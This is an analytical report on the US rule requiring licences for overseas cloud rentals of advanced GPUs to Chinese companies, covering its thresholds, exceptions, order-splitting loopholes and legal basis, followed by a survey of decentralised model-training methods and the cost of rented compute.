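The threshold, equivalent to 757 H100s, is less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception. INF Tech's racks in Jakarta are about seven times the threshold, and the cluster ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia is more than a hundred times the threshold. Renting 757 H100s would cost about $16 million a year at the typical contract price of March 2026, so a Chinese startup can still spend a lot on rented GPUs before its provider needs a licence under this section.

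The threshold measures how much computing power the customers can use at once, apparently regardless of how long they use it. If so, renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a weekend would meet the threshold, but renting the same company 700 for three years would not.

The rule does not clearly settle how to count several customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A cloud that rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another could count as providing 6.3 million TPP twice or 12.7 million once. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, which gives a cautious operator a reason to add the rentals together.

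A rental can also need a licence long after the chips have arrived. The older rules depended mostly on what the seller knew at the time of sale. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody moves or sells the machines. If the Japanese cloud rented the Shanghai company 300 B200s in 2027 and another 100 in 2028, the cloud itself would need a licence for the increase, even if it had bought the servers second-hand and taken no part in the original export. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

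An operator can't avoid the rule by building its own servers around American chips either. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this exemption doesn't apply when someone knows of a forbidden use.

### What the seller has to find out

Aivres sold racks to Indosat and reportedly knew that INF Tech would rent them. Most server makers know less about their buyers' customers, and until November they had little reason to ask. A note to section 744.24 now requires a seller who claims not to know of a forbidden use to have obtained information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in a D:5 country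 or Macau.

That question is broader than the test for needing a licence. A Singapore company with a 10% Chinese investor might have no Chinese parent, so renting to it might need no licence, but the cloud would still have to find out about the investor and tell its supplier. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, which has a single Singaporean owner on paper, shows why a supplier might need to look further.

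If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, that is a red flag, and BIS will presume that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves it before going ahead. This reverses suppliers' old incentive not to ask, which arose because a supplier that had heard nothing about Chinese renters could usually ship.

A small cloud that knows its renters only by email address and card number could therefore have trouble buying its next server. A host on Vast.ai with eight H100s would probably avoid this problem, because its whole machine has a TPP of about 127,000 and can't supply 12 million to anyone. A cloud with 2,000 H100s and no ownership records can't give its supplier the same assurance. The supplier may require it to verify every renter, even though the rule doesn't.

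The duty can extend beyond the direct customer. BIS says in the rule's preamble that a data centre may be serving a covered company if it rents to another customer that trains models for that company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. Read literally, this could cover a British startup that rents 800 H100s in Norway and sells a retailer in Shanghai access to its chatbot, though BIS may not have intended that. To check for such cases, the Norwegian cloud would need to know who uses its customer's products, and it can't learn this from the machines if it rents them as bare metal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that operators may have to amend their contracts to get the information.

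Lenders also have a reason to ask who the customers are, because GPU loans depend on rental contracts, and a contract with a Chinese customer may now be worthless without a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) addresses companies that finance data centres as well as those that own or supply them.

BIS receives none of this information automatically. The seller has to keep records of the checks and produce them if BIS asks, so BIS needs some other reason to suspect a small provider before it will look at the provider's customers. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule would have made some overseas operators send BIS a customer list twice a year.

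### Existing rentals and exceptions

The rule does not permanently exempt rentals that were already under way. A data centre that was providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before 19 November must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS has been slow to process licences in recent years, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline.

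The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is also vague. The data centre may "face future export restrictions", which would be serious for a cloud that needs new GPUs every year, but less so for an operator that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift, so it is unclear what an operator would be violating on 18 February.

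No licence is needed for computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the one that chooses the next video on TikTok. The system must exist solely to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it can't generate anything new. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS. This exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest recommender systems.

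It will be hard to police, because the same GPU can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. An operator that manages the cluster might notice the difference in its readings, but one that rents out bare metal would have to rely mainly on ByteDance's word. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres serving Chinese tenants in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-form video platform, and says this is probably ByteDance. How much of that business needs a licence depends largely on how BIS interprets "exclusively".

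The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia has never left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence under this section, but would need one in Norway. American-owned sites abroad are not exempt, so a CoreWeave site in Norway needs a licence on the same terms as a Norwegian company's. ChinaTalk expects the government to change the treatment of domestic data centres. Until it does, the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent chips in the United States, even though it is meant to keep them from using American computing power.

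### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted, and it can add others. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian cloud can't avoid it by buying from a dealer in Kuala Lumpur. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

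Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. AWS can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia if its suppliers file these reports, while a Malaysian cloud needs a licence even for a single server with eight H100s. The low-volume exception would have covered that server, but it was removed along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Small clouds in many other countries are better off. A Polish company with no Chinese renters can now buy any number of H100s, because BIS has abolished the national allocations. The burden, which used to fall on nearly every country outside a favoured few, now falls on companies without an American parent in a handful of places where BIS suspects diversion.

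BIS also warns that countries whose governments "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade in export status. In the week before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparing the two figures, officials could notice a company that had imported 10,000 GPUs but used enough electricity for only 2,000, though they would not learn who was renting those 2,000.

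### Splitting an order among twenty providers

Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 14,000 H100s. Renting them all from one data centre would give it about 222 million TPP, more than 18 times the threshold. If it instead rented 700 from each of twenty unrelated providers outside the five countries, each would supply about 11.1 million TPP, so on the plain wording of section 744.24 none would need a licence. Each provider could truthfully tell its supplier who the customer was and how much the customer rented. BIS does not appear to have ruled on such a case, but several parts of the rule could apply.

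The most obvious is the provision on linked data centres. BIS adds up capacity across sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", even if their only connection is digital. A provider can't put 700 H100s in each of two buildings, run them as one pool and count them separately. An aggregator such as Hyperbolic might create the same link between companies that have never dealt with each other, if its software moved a customer's work among their clusters. Listing twenty clouds on one website would be a weaker case for adding up their capacity, since the clusters could still run separately.

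The Chinese company could link the twenty clusters itself by installing its own software on all of them and dividing its work among them. The sites would then arguably be operating together, but the providers might not know. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows of the forbidden use, and knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use. A provider might have reason to suspect it if its cluster exchanged data with nineteen others around the clock, but would have none if it saw only ordinary internet traffic.

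In law, a customer can't conceal a large rental by adding an intermediary. If a Singapore reseller rents 1,400 H100s from one data centre and passes them to the Chinese company, the data centre is still providing them "to or for" a covered company. The same should be true if two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent each rent 700 at that site. But if the reseller rents 700 from each of twenty unlinked data centres, each site stays below the threshold, just as it would if the company rented directly.

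BIS has a second test that is harder for small providers to pass. Section 744.23, a regulation from October 2023, requires a licence to supply chips "for" a covered company. BIS now says this includes chips for a data centre where one covered company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing power. The test has no minimum size. A provider that bought 1,000 H100s to rent 700 to the Chinese company would fail, because that company would have 70% of the capacity. To pass, each of the twenty providers would need at least 1,400 H100s, or 28,000 in total. If each provider had only 100, the customer could rent no more than 50 from each and would need 280 providers.

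The 50% test therefore closes much of the gap for clouds that exist to serve a single Chinese customer, which is how several of the reported deals worked. It does less to restrict providers with many customers. It is also unclear whether the test covers machines that a provider bought for European customers and only later rented to a Chinese company, since they were not originally "for" that company. Much may also depend on whether BIS treats the whole building or one tenant's machines as the data centre. Small clouds often rent space in a large building, so 700 H100s could be all of a provider's capacity but a small fraction of the site's.

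BIS can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular customer or destination. BIS could stop the arrangement with twenty such letters, without amending the rule. It might also accuse the customer of deliberate evasion, which US export rules forbid, though keeping an order below a published limit is weak evidence of that. Both responses require BIS to learn about all twenty rentals. A server maker that supplied several of the providers could notice the same name in their customer checks, but nobody has to report that name to BIS while each rental is below the threshold.

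Such a deal would be difficult to arrange. During the shortage of early 2026, many providers could not supply even 64 H100s, and this customer would have to find 700 in each of twenty places. The customer would also have twenty separate clusters, which would suit some workloads much better than others.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that rented GPUs abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It calls these numbers "illustrative, not gospel". Chinese companies rarely disclose what they rent, so ChinaTalk relied partly on data about the capacity of large data centres from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and counted the sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. By that count, sites in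 Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October.

The estimates vary a good deal with the method. In April ChinaTalk had put rented GPUs at more than a third of all Chinese computing power. The fall to a fifth came with a new model, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies were renting less. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, gave 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It subtracted American labs' use from the world's rented computing power and estimated how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using. The upper end is therefore the maximum possible, and according to the analysis a figure near 670,000 is likelier if press reports are accurate.

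According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs in six leading models from four Chinese labs that the labs had used Blackwell chips. The labs couldn't have bought those chips lawfully, so they must have rented or smuggled them, but the signs don't show which.

About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch can see at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. This concentration may partly reflect Epoch's method, since it tracks large sites and would miss a few hundred GPUs in a shared building. The concentration limits what Chinese companies could gain by splitting their orders. At 757 H100s each, it would take nearly 1,600 unlinked data centres to replace the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, and the largest directory of GPU clouds lists only 588 companies. Twenty providers with 700 each would supply 14,000 H100s, about 1% of that total. That would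 matter a great deal to one startup, but splitting orders could not preserve China's rented capacity as a whole.

ChinaTalk also estimated how much later the rule would make Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each additional ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. Stopping 80% instead of 30% would add more than five months. The result depends on how many licences BIS grants, how broadly it reads the recommender exception, and how much capacity Chinese companies still get through intermediaries. The delay in what Chinese models can do could be shorter than the delay in computing power, because labs can copy methods and outputs from their American rivals.

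### The market since the announcement

Some chip sellers have reportedly gone much further than the rule requires. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that sellers told neoclouds they would get no more Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. The report relied on two unnamed people, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*. The rule lets a Norwegian cloud rent 100 H100s to a Chinese startup without a licence, but a seller following the reported policy would then stop supplying that cloud with Nvidia chips.

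The sellers' caution makes sense because a seller that accepts some Chinese customers has to check how many GPUs each one rents, whether the sites are linked and whether anyone crosses 12 million TPP next year. Refusing all of them is simpler, and in a shortage the seller loses little revenue because somebody else will buy the chips. For customers who want to split their orders, the refusal may be a bigger obstacle than the law, since each of the twenty providers would risk its own supply. But it also affects Chinese companies whose rentals the government chose not to restrict, and it gives clouds a new reason to avoid finding out that a customer is Chinese.

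Sellers were also looking for new buyers for GPUs they had meant to send to data centres with Chinese renters. That will test Datasection's claim that it could replace its main customer within about a week. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, about ten times the value of Datasection's two reported contracts with Tencent. Some of that business may only be waiting for licences.

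The rule caused only part of the disruption. In early November, before BIS had announced anything, Oracle cancelled its reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. Nvidia's halt on AI server shipments to South-East Asia followed the announcement and covers four of the five countries that now need licences. Chips already on their way on 19 November could still arrive under the old rules until 21 December.

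SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may train more at home and rent GPUs abroad for inference. The rule does not generally distinguish between training and inference, so a large inference service needs a licence as well. But inference is easier to split into pieces below the threshold, because a company can send users' requests to different sites.

### BIS's authority and its claim about past rentals

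In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not in itself subject to the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress then passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for BIS's present powers. WilmerHale questions whether that act authorizes all of the new rule, since BIS seems to be regulating a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

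BIS can reply that it regulates chips, and that it has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. It calls the new control "a logical extension" of those restrictions. This argument is persuasive when a server maker ships B200s to a data centre that will rent them to a Chinese company, because the shipment is an export and BIS can attach conditions to it. It is less persuasive when a Japanese cloud signs a new customer for servers it has owned for two years. The servers stay where they are and keep the same owner, so BIS can require a licence only by calling the change of customer a "transfer". A court could uphold the rule for new shipments and reject it for machines already in place.

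The argument over past rentals is sharper. BIS writes in the preamble that the 2023 regulation "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to covered companies. In its view, the regulation always applied when a covered company directly or indirectly bought the chips or was the main remote user of the data centre. BIS tells companies that broke the requirement to disclose it voluntarily. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed for three years without the industry noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

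The word "for" does give BIS's reading some support. If Tencent was the only user of Datasection's B200s near Osaka, it is natural to say that Datasection bought them for Tencent. BIS has a stronger case with Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that reportedly paid Megaspeed for hardware in advance, because its reading also covers indirect purchasers. But in 2023 BIS asked the public what it should do about Chinese access through clouds. As late as May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) described the same requirement as covering exports "to" companies with a Chinese parent. A company that relied on those statements would have a good defence, particularly against a criminal charge. Datasection's defence would be stronger if, as it says, the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. The law firms that dispute BIS's reading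 advise the companies affected, but they base their objection on BIS's own published statements.

The claim also puts some operators in a difficult position before the February deadline. A cloud that rents 80% of its capacity to one Chinese company needs a licence to continue, but by applying it would disclose a rental that BIS thinks was unlawful from the start. If it instead ends the contract and says nothing, BIS might never learn of the rental. A cloud that rents the same number of GPUs to the same customer, but has enough other business to keep that customer's share below half, risks much less by applying.

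The Remote Access Security Act could settle the question of authority for the future. The bill would extend the 2018 act to cover foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other controlled technology through cloud services, so BIS would no longer have to describe a change of customer as a transfer. The House passed it in January 2026, but by late November the Senate had not. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government broader power over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again, and BIS will probably still be relying on its existing powers at the February deadline.

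## Training one model on GPUs scattered across providers

A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of twenty providers could easily give each cluster a different job. Using all the clusters for a single training run is much harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and the internet is far slower than the network inside a data centre. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train models while exchanging far less data. Several groups have used these methods to train models on scattered machines, though with about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models.

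### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to train a model on many machines is to give each machine a full copy. At every step, each machine processes its own batch of text and calculates a gradient, which lists how each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) should change. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. A large run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

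The gradient contains one number per parameter, so at two bytes each, the gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues' *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) gives a speed of up to 3.2 terabits per second for links between servers in a good data centre, which is enough to send the gradient in less than half a second. Over an internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, it takes about 19 minutes. The usual method of averaging gradients across machines roughly doubles the traffic. Since a training step in a large cluster lasts only seconds, machines connected at internet speeds like this would spend nearly all their time waiting. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections would take 5,000 years.

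### Exchanging less data, less often

Most scattered runs use some version of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, up to about 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
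4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model from the start of the round.
6. Every site takes the updated model and begins the next round.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵢ is the copy at site i after local training, the average difference over k sites is Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ). In the simplest version, the new shared model is θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the outer update. When α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. The original DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward.

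Sites that exchange updates every 500 steps communicate 500 times less often than sites that do so at every step. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't fully correct this. Epoch AI cites results in which using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

Compression reduces the traffic further. INTELLECT-1, an early run, sent each difference as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one. Combined with 100 steps between exchanges, this cut communication by a factor of 400. A newer method, SparseLoCo, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site saves what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next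 round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each site's update shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

### The main runs

The table compares three runs that trained a model from scratch. Pluralis-8B's developers measured its FLOP figure. The other two FLOP figures are based on the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Covenant-72B's share of peak speed is estimated from its reported batch size and timings.

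| Run | Parameters and tokens | FLOP | Machines at one time | Share of peak speed | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | 36–41% | Vetted partners |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 sites, usually with eight B200s each | About 22% | Anyone with the hardware |
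| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' GPUs and 44 of the developer's | 24% | Anyone with a suitable GPU, up to the cap |

Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained INTELLECT-1 on servers lent by 30 partners on three continents. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates with the others, which took anywhere from one minute to seven or eight. The GPUs were computing 83% of the time with servers around the world, and 96% with all of them in the United States. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the GPUs reached a share of their peak speed close to the 38–43% that Meta achieved with 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.

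INTELLECT-1 was weaker than a conventionally trained model of similar size. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which took about 40% more computation to train and scored higher on all seven tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7% and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Differences in training data could explain some of the gap.

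In 2025, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, a finished model with 32 billion parameters. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) argues that this suits scattered machines because they don't have to work in step. Each contributor's machine downloads the model and sends back its attempts, which are small, while a separate group of machines updates the parameters. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Anyone could contribute, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributed machines. These did about four times as much computation as the machines that updated the model. INTELLECT-2 did only slightly better than QwQ-32B on mathematics and coding. Comparing this run with the others by tokens or FLOP isn't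 useful, because most of the model's training happened before the run began. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

Covenant-72B is the largest scattered training run with a documented token count. Its developer, Covenant AI, runs the Templar network, which coordinates contributors through a blockchain and rewards them for useful work. At least 70 contributors took part, and the system accepted updates from up to 20 in each round. Because strangers might send useless or harmful updates, a validator program tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model. It also checked whether an update helped most on the text assigned to its contributor, which made copied work easier to catch.

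Lidin and colleagues report that sites trained for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds communicating, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. They also say each site downloaded at no more than 500 megabits per second. At that speed, fetching 2-gigabyte updates from 19 other sites would take about ten minutes rather than the reported 70 seconds, so the limit may have applied to each GPU instead of each site. If the exchange did take ten minutes, the GPUs were computing only about two-thirds of the time.

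The model's quality is more impressive. Across the seven tests, Covenant-72B averaged 69.6%, against 69.3% for K2, a centrally trained model that used about 15% more computation. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which used about 75% more, averaged 71.3%. The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and training data has improved since. Covenant-72B's training also ended with a small set of higher-quality text. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU in the final comparison but only 61.1% in an earlier comparison in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), so that last stage may explain much of its lead over K2 on that test.

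More computation doesn't guarantee a better model. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint of Nous Research's Consilience 40B, which only approved partners could help train. It had been trained with nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained with China Mobile in July 2025. But the size of a training run also depends on how much text the model processes. A model with 107 billion parameters would have to train on about 740 billion tokens to match the computation used for Covenant-72B. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the results.

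### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machine stores the gradient and the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameter itself. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,150 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes and eight B200s have about 1,440, which helps explain why Covenant AI asked for B200s.

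Pluralis Research divided its model into seven stages so that gaming GPUs could take part. Each machine held the layers for one stage and passed its results to a machine holding the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that this solves the memory problem but requires constant communication. A single text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of results at each boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed 100-fold without further loss. Contributors' machines then typically spent about half as long communicating as computing.

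The run lasted 40 days and used machines from 330 contributors. Training continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of peak computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a central H100 cluster training a similar model. The model's training error stayed close to that of a centrally run version, but that version used the same compression and covered less than half the run. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable home machines did little damage, but not how much the compression reduced quality.

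Pluralis-8B was also small. Together, its GPUs had about the peak speed of 40 H100s, so five rented servers with eight H100s each could have done the same amount of computation in a little over three weeks, for about $65,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

### The distance from the largest runs

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the largest conventional runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, scattered runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

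Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen within the decade. It expects the methods to work at much larger scale but doubts that volunteers and token networks can gather enough GPUs. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network that fast could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train models of GPT-4's generation. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI computing for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that scattered runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and suggests that the current growth of 20-fold a year could last three to six years. But at that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so growth would have to slow for the longer estimate to hold.

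Progress in 2026 seems to have fallen behind the earlier trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025, and Pluralis-8B is below it. Another year on trend would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by late 2026, and nobody appears to have reported one. Epoch AI may also have overestimated Templar's speed. It put the network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than one of the largest data centres. Covenant-72B's reported batch sizes and timings imply about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make it more than 4,000 times slower.

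Large companies can connect their own sites far more easily than a renter can connect GPUs from scattered providers. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of training in one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites. Sites that large are hard to hide from a regulator, unlike 700 GPUs in a shared building.

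### Could a customer join twenty rentals?

Epoch AI's doubts about volunteers don't apply to a company that can pay for its GPUs. A company that rented all twenty clusters would also avoid some of the problems that Covenant AI and Pluralis had to solve. It wouldn't need to reward strangers or test their updates for cheating, and it could choose similar machines at every site.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B, would take about seven months on 14,000 H100s in one place, running at 40% of peak speed. Training across twenty sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation for the same quality, if we extrapolate from the loss that Epoch AI cites for eight sites. The run would then take just over a year and cost about $170 million more at $3 per GPU-hour. This estimate is rough because nobody has publicly tested DiLoCo on twenty clusters of that size.

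Many of the smallest providers would not have enough memory. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 16,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 servers with eight H100s each, connected by fast links. A Vast.ai host with one server could have been a site for INTELLECT-1, but not for this run.

Bandwidth would be a problem only on slow connections. With SparseLoCo's compression, each site would fetch about 500 gigabytes per round from the other nineteen. That would take more than an hour at 1 gigabit per second but about seven minutes at 10. A cloud with 700 H100s could reasonably have a 10-gigabit connection.

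Unreliable machines are less of an obstacle than they once were. INTELLECT-1's software dropped any server that sent no signal for six seconds and continued with the rest. In Google's simulations with frequent hardware failures, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for conventional training. Losing one of twenty large clusters would still remove 5% of the computing power, and the customer might wait weeks for a replacement. Covenant AI had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer contributors took part than planned.

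Developers have little reason to scatter the training of smaller models. The 160 B200s that could contribute to Covenant-72B in any round have a combined TPP of about 5.8 million, less than half the remote-access rule's threshold for one data centre. A Chinese company could therefore rent that many from a single provider with enough other customers, without needing a licence. The same computation on H100s would cost about $1 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

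### Wider access and weaker oversight

Developers of these methods want to reduce a few large companies' control over AI. Avraham and colleagues argue that few groups can assemble the clusters that conventional training requires, while many GPUs in homes and universities go unused. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has called training on scattered GPUs a "political technology" because it lets outsiders take part.

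So far, access has widened less than this suggests. Anyone with eight B200s could join Covenant-72B, but those would cost about $340,000 at the price Indosat paid per GPU. Pluralis accepted much cheaper hardware, but its limit of 60 contributors at a time kept out two-thirds of those who tried to join. Pluralis could also presumably have assembled the full model itself, because it ran machines at every stage and saved the model's state to cloud storage every 500 steps, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full model.

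The concern for regulators is that each provider would see only a fragment of the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large central clusters have been attractive targets for governance because they are easy to detect and belong to few companies. Epoch AI warns that rules that depend on training happening in large data centres may not cover scattered runs. A provider whose customer used DiLoCo would see busy GPUs and a burst of traffic every half hour or so, but it might not see connections to the other sites. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so their traffic would have looked much like ordinary backups.

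The public runs were easier to oversee than this suggests, because each had a coordinator. Prime Intellect knew its partners, Covenant AI's validator filtered updates, and a Pluralis server controlled which machines could join. A government could have questioned any of these companies, or asked Cloudflare to close the storage accounts. A customer that rented twenty clusters to train its own model would coordinate the run itself. If it used a different company name with each provider, investigators would have to compare ownership records from several providers to link the rentals.

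## What a few hundred rented GPUs can do

One cluster of a few hundred GPUs is much easier to rent and use than twenty such clusters. A useful example is 758 H100s, the smallest number that crosses the remote-access rule's threshold. What a customer can do with them depends mostly on whether it trains a model from scratch or starts with one that someone else has published.

### Training from scratch

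Running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 758 H100s would complete:

758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The rented cluster would therefore do roughly a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and less than 1% of that used to train Grok 4.

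The rental comes to 1.64 million GPU-hours. At the median posted prices that Sarı found in early November, it would cost $5.3 million with a reservation or $6.4 million on demand. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai to $6.98 on Azure. At those prices, the rental would cost between $2.4 million and $11.4 million, though the lowest figure is unrealistic because Vast.ai mostly rents out single servers.

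The cluster is more capable than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests, because developers now need far less computation to produce an equally good model. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that does arithmetic just as fast but has slower links between chips. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from August 2025, in 2.1 million H100-hours. The 758 H100s could do that much work in about 115 days, for around $7 million. But these figures leave out failed experiments, staff and data, and OpenAI had years of experience with larger models. A new company with the same GPUs would probably produce a worse model.

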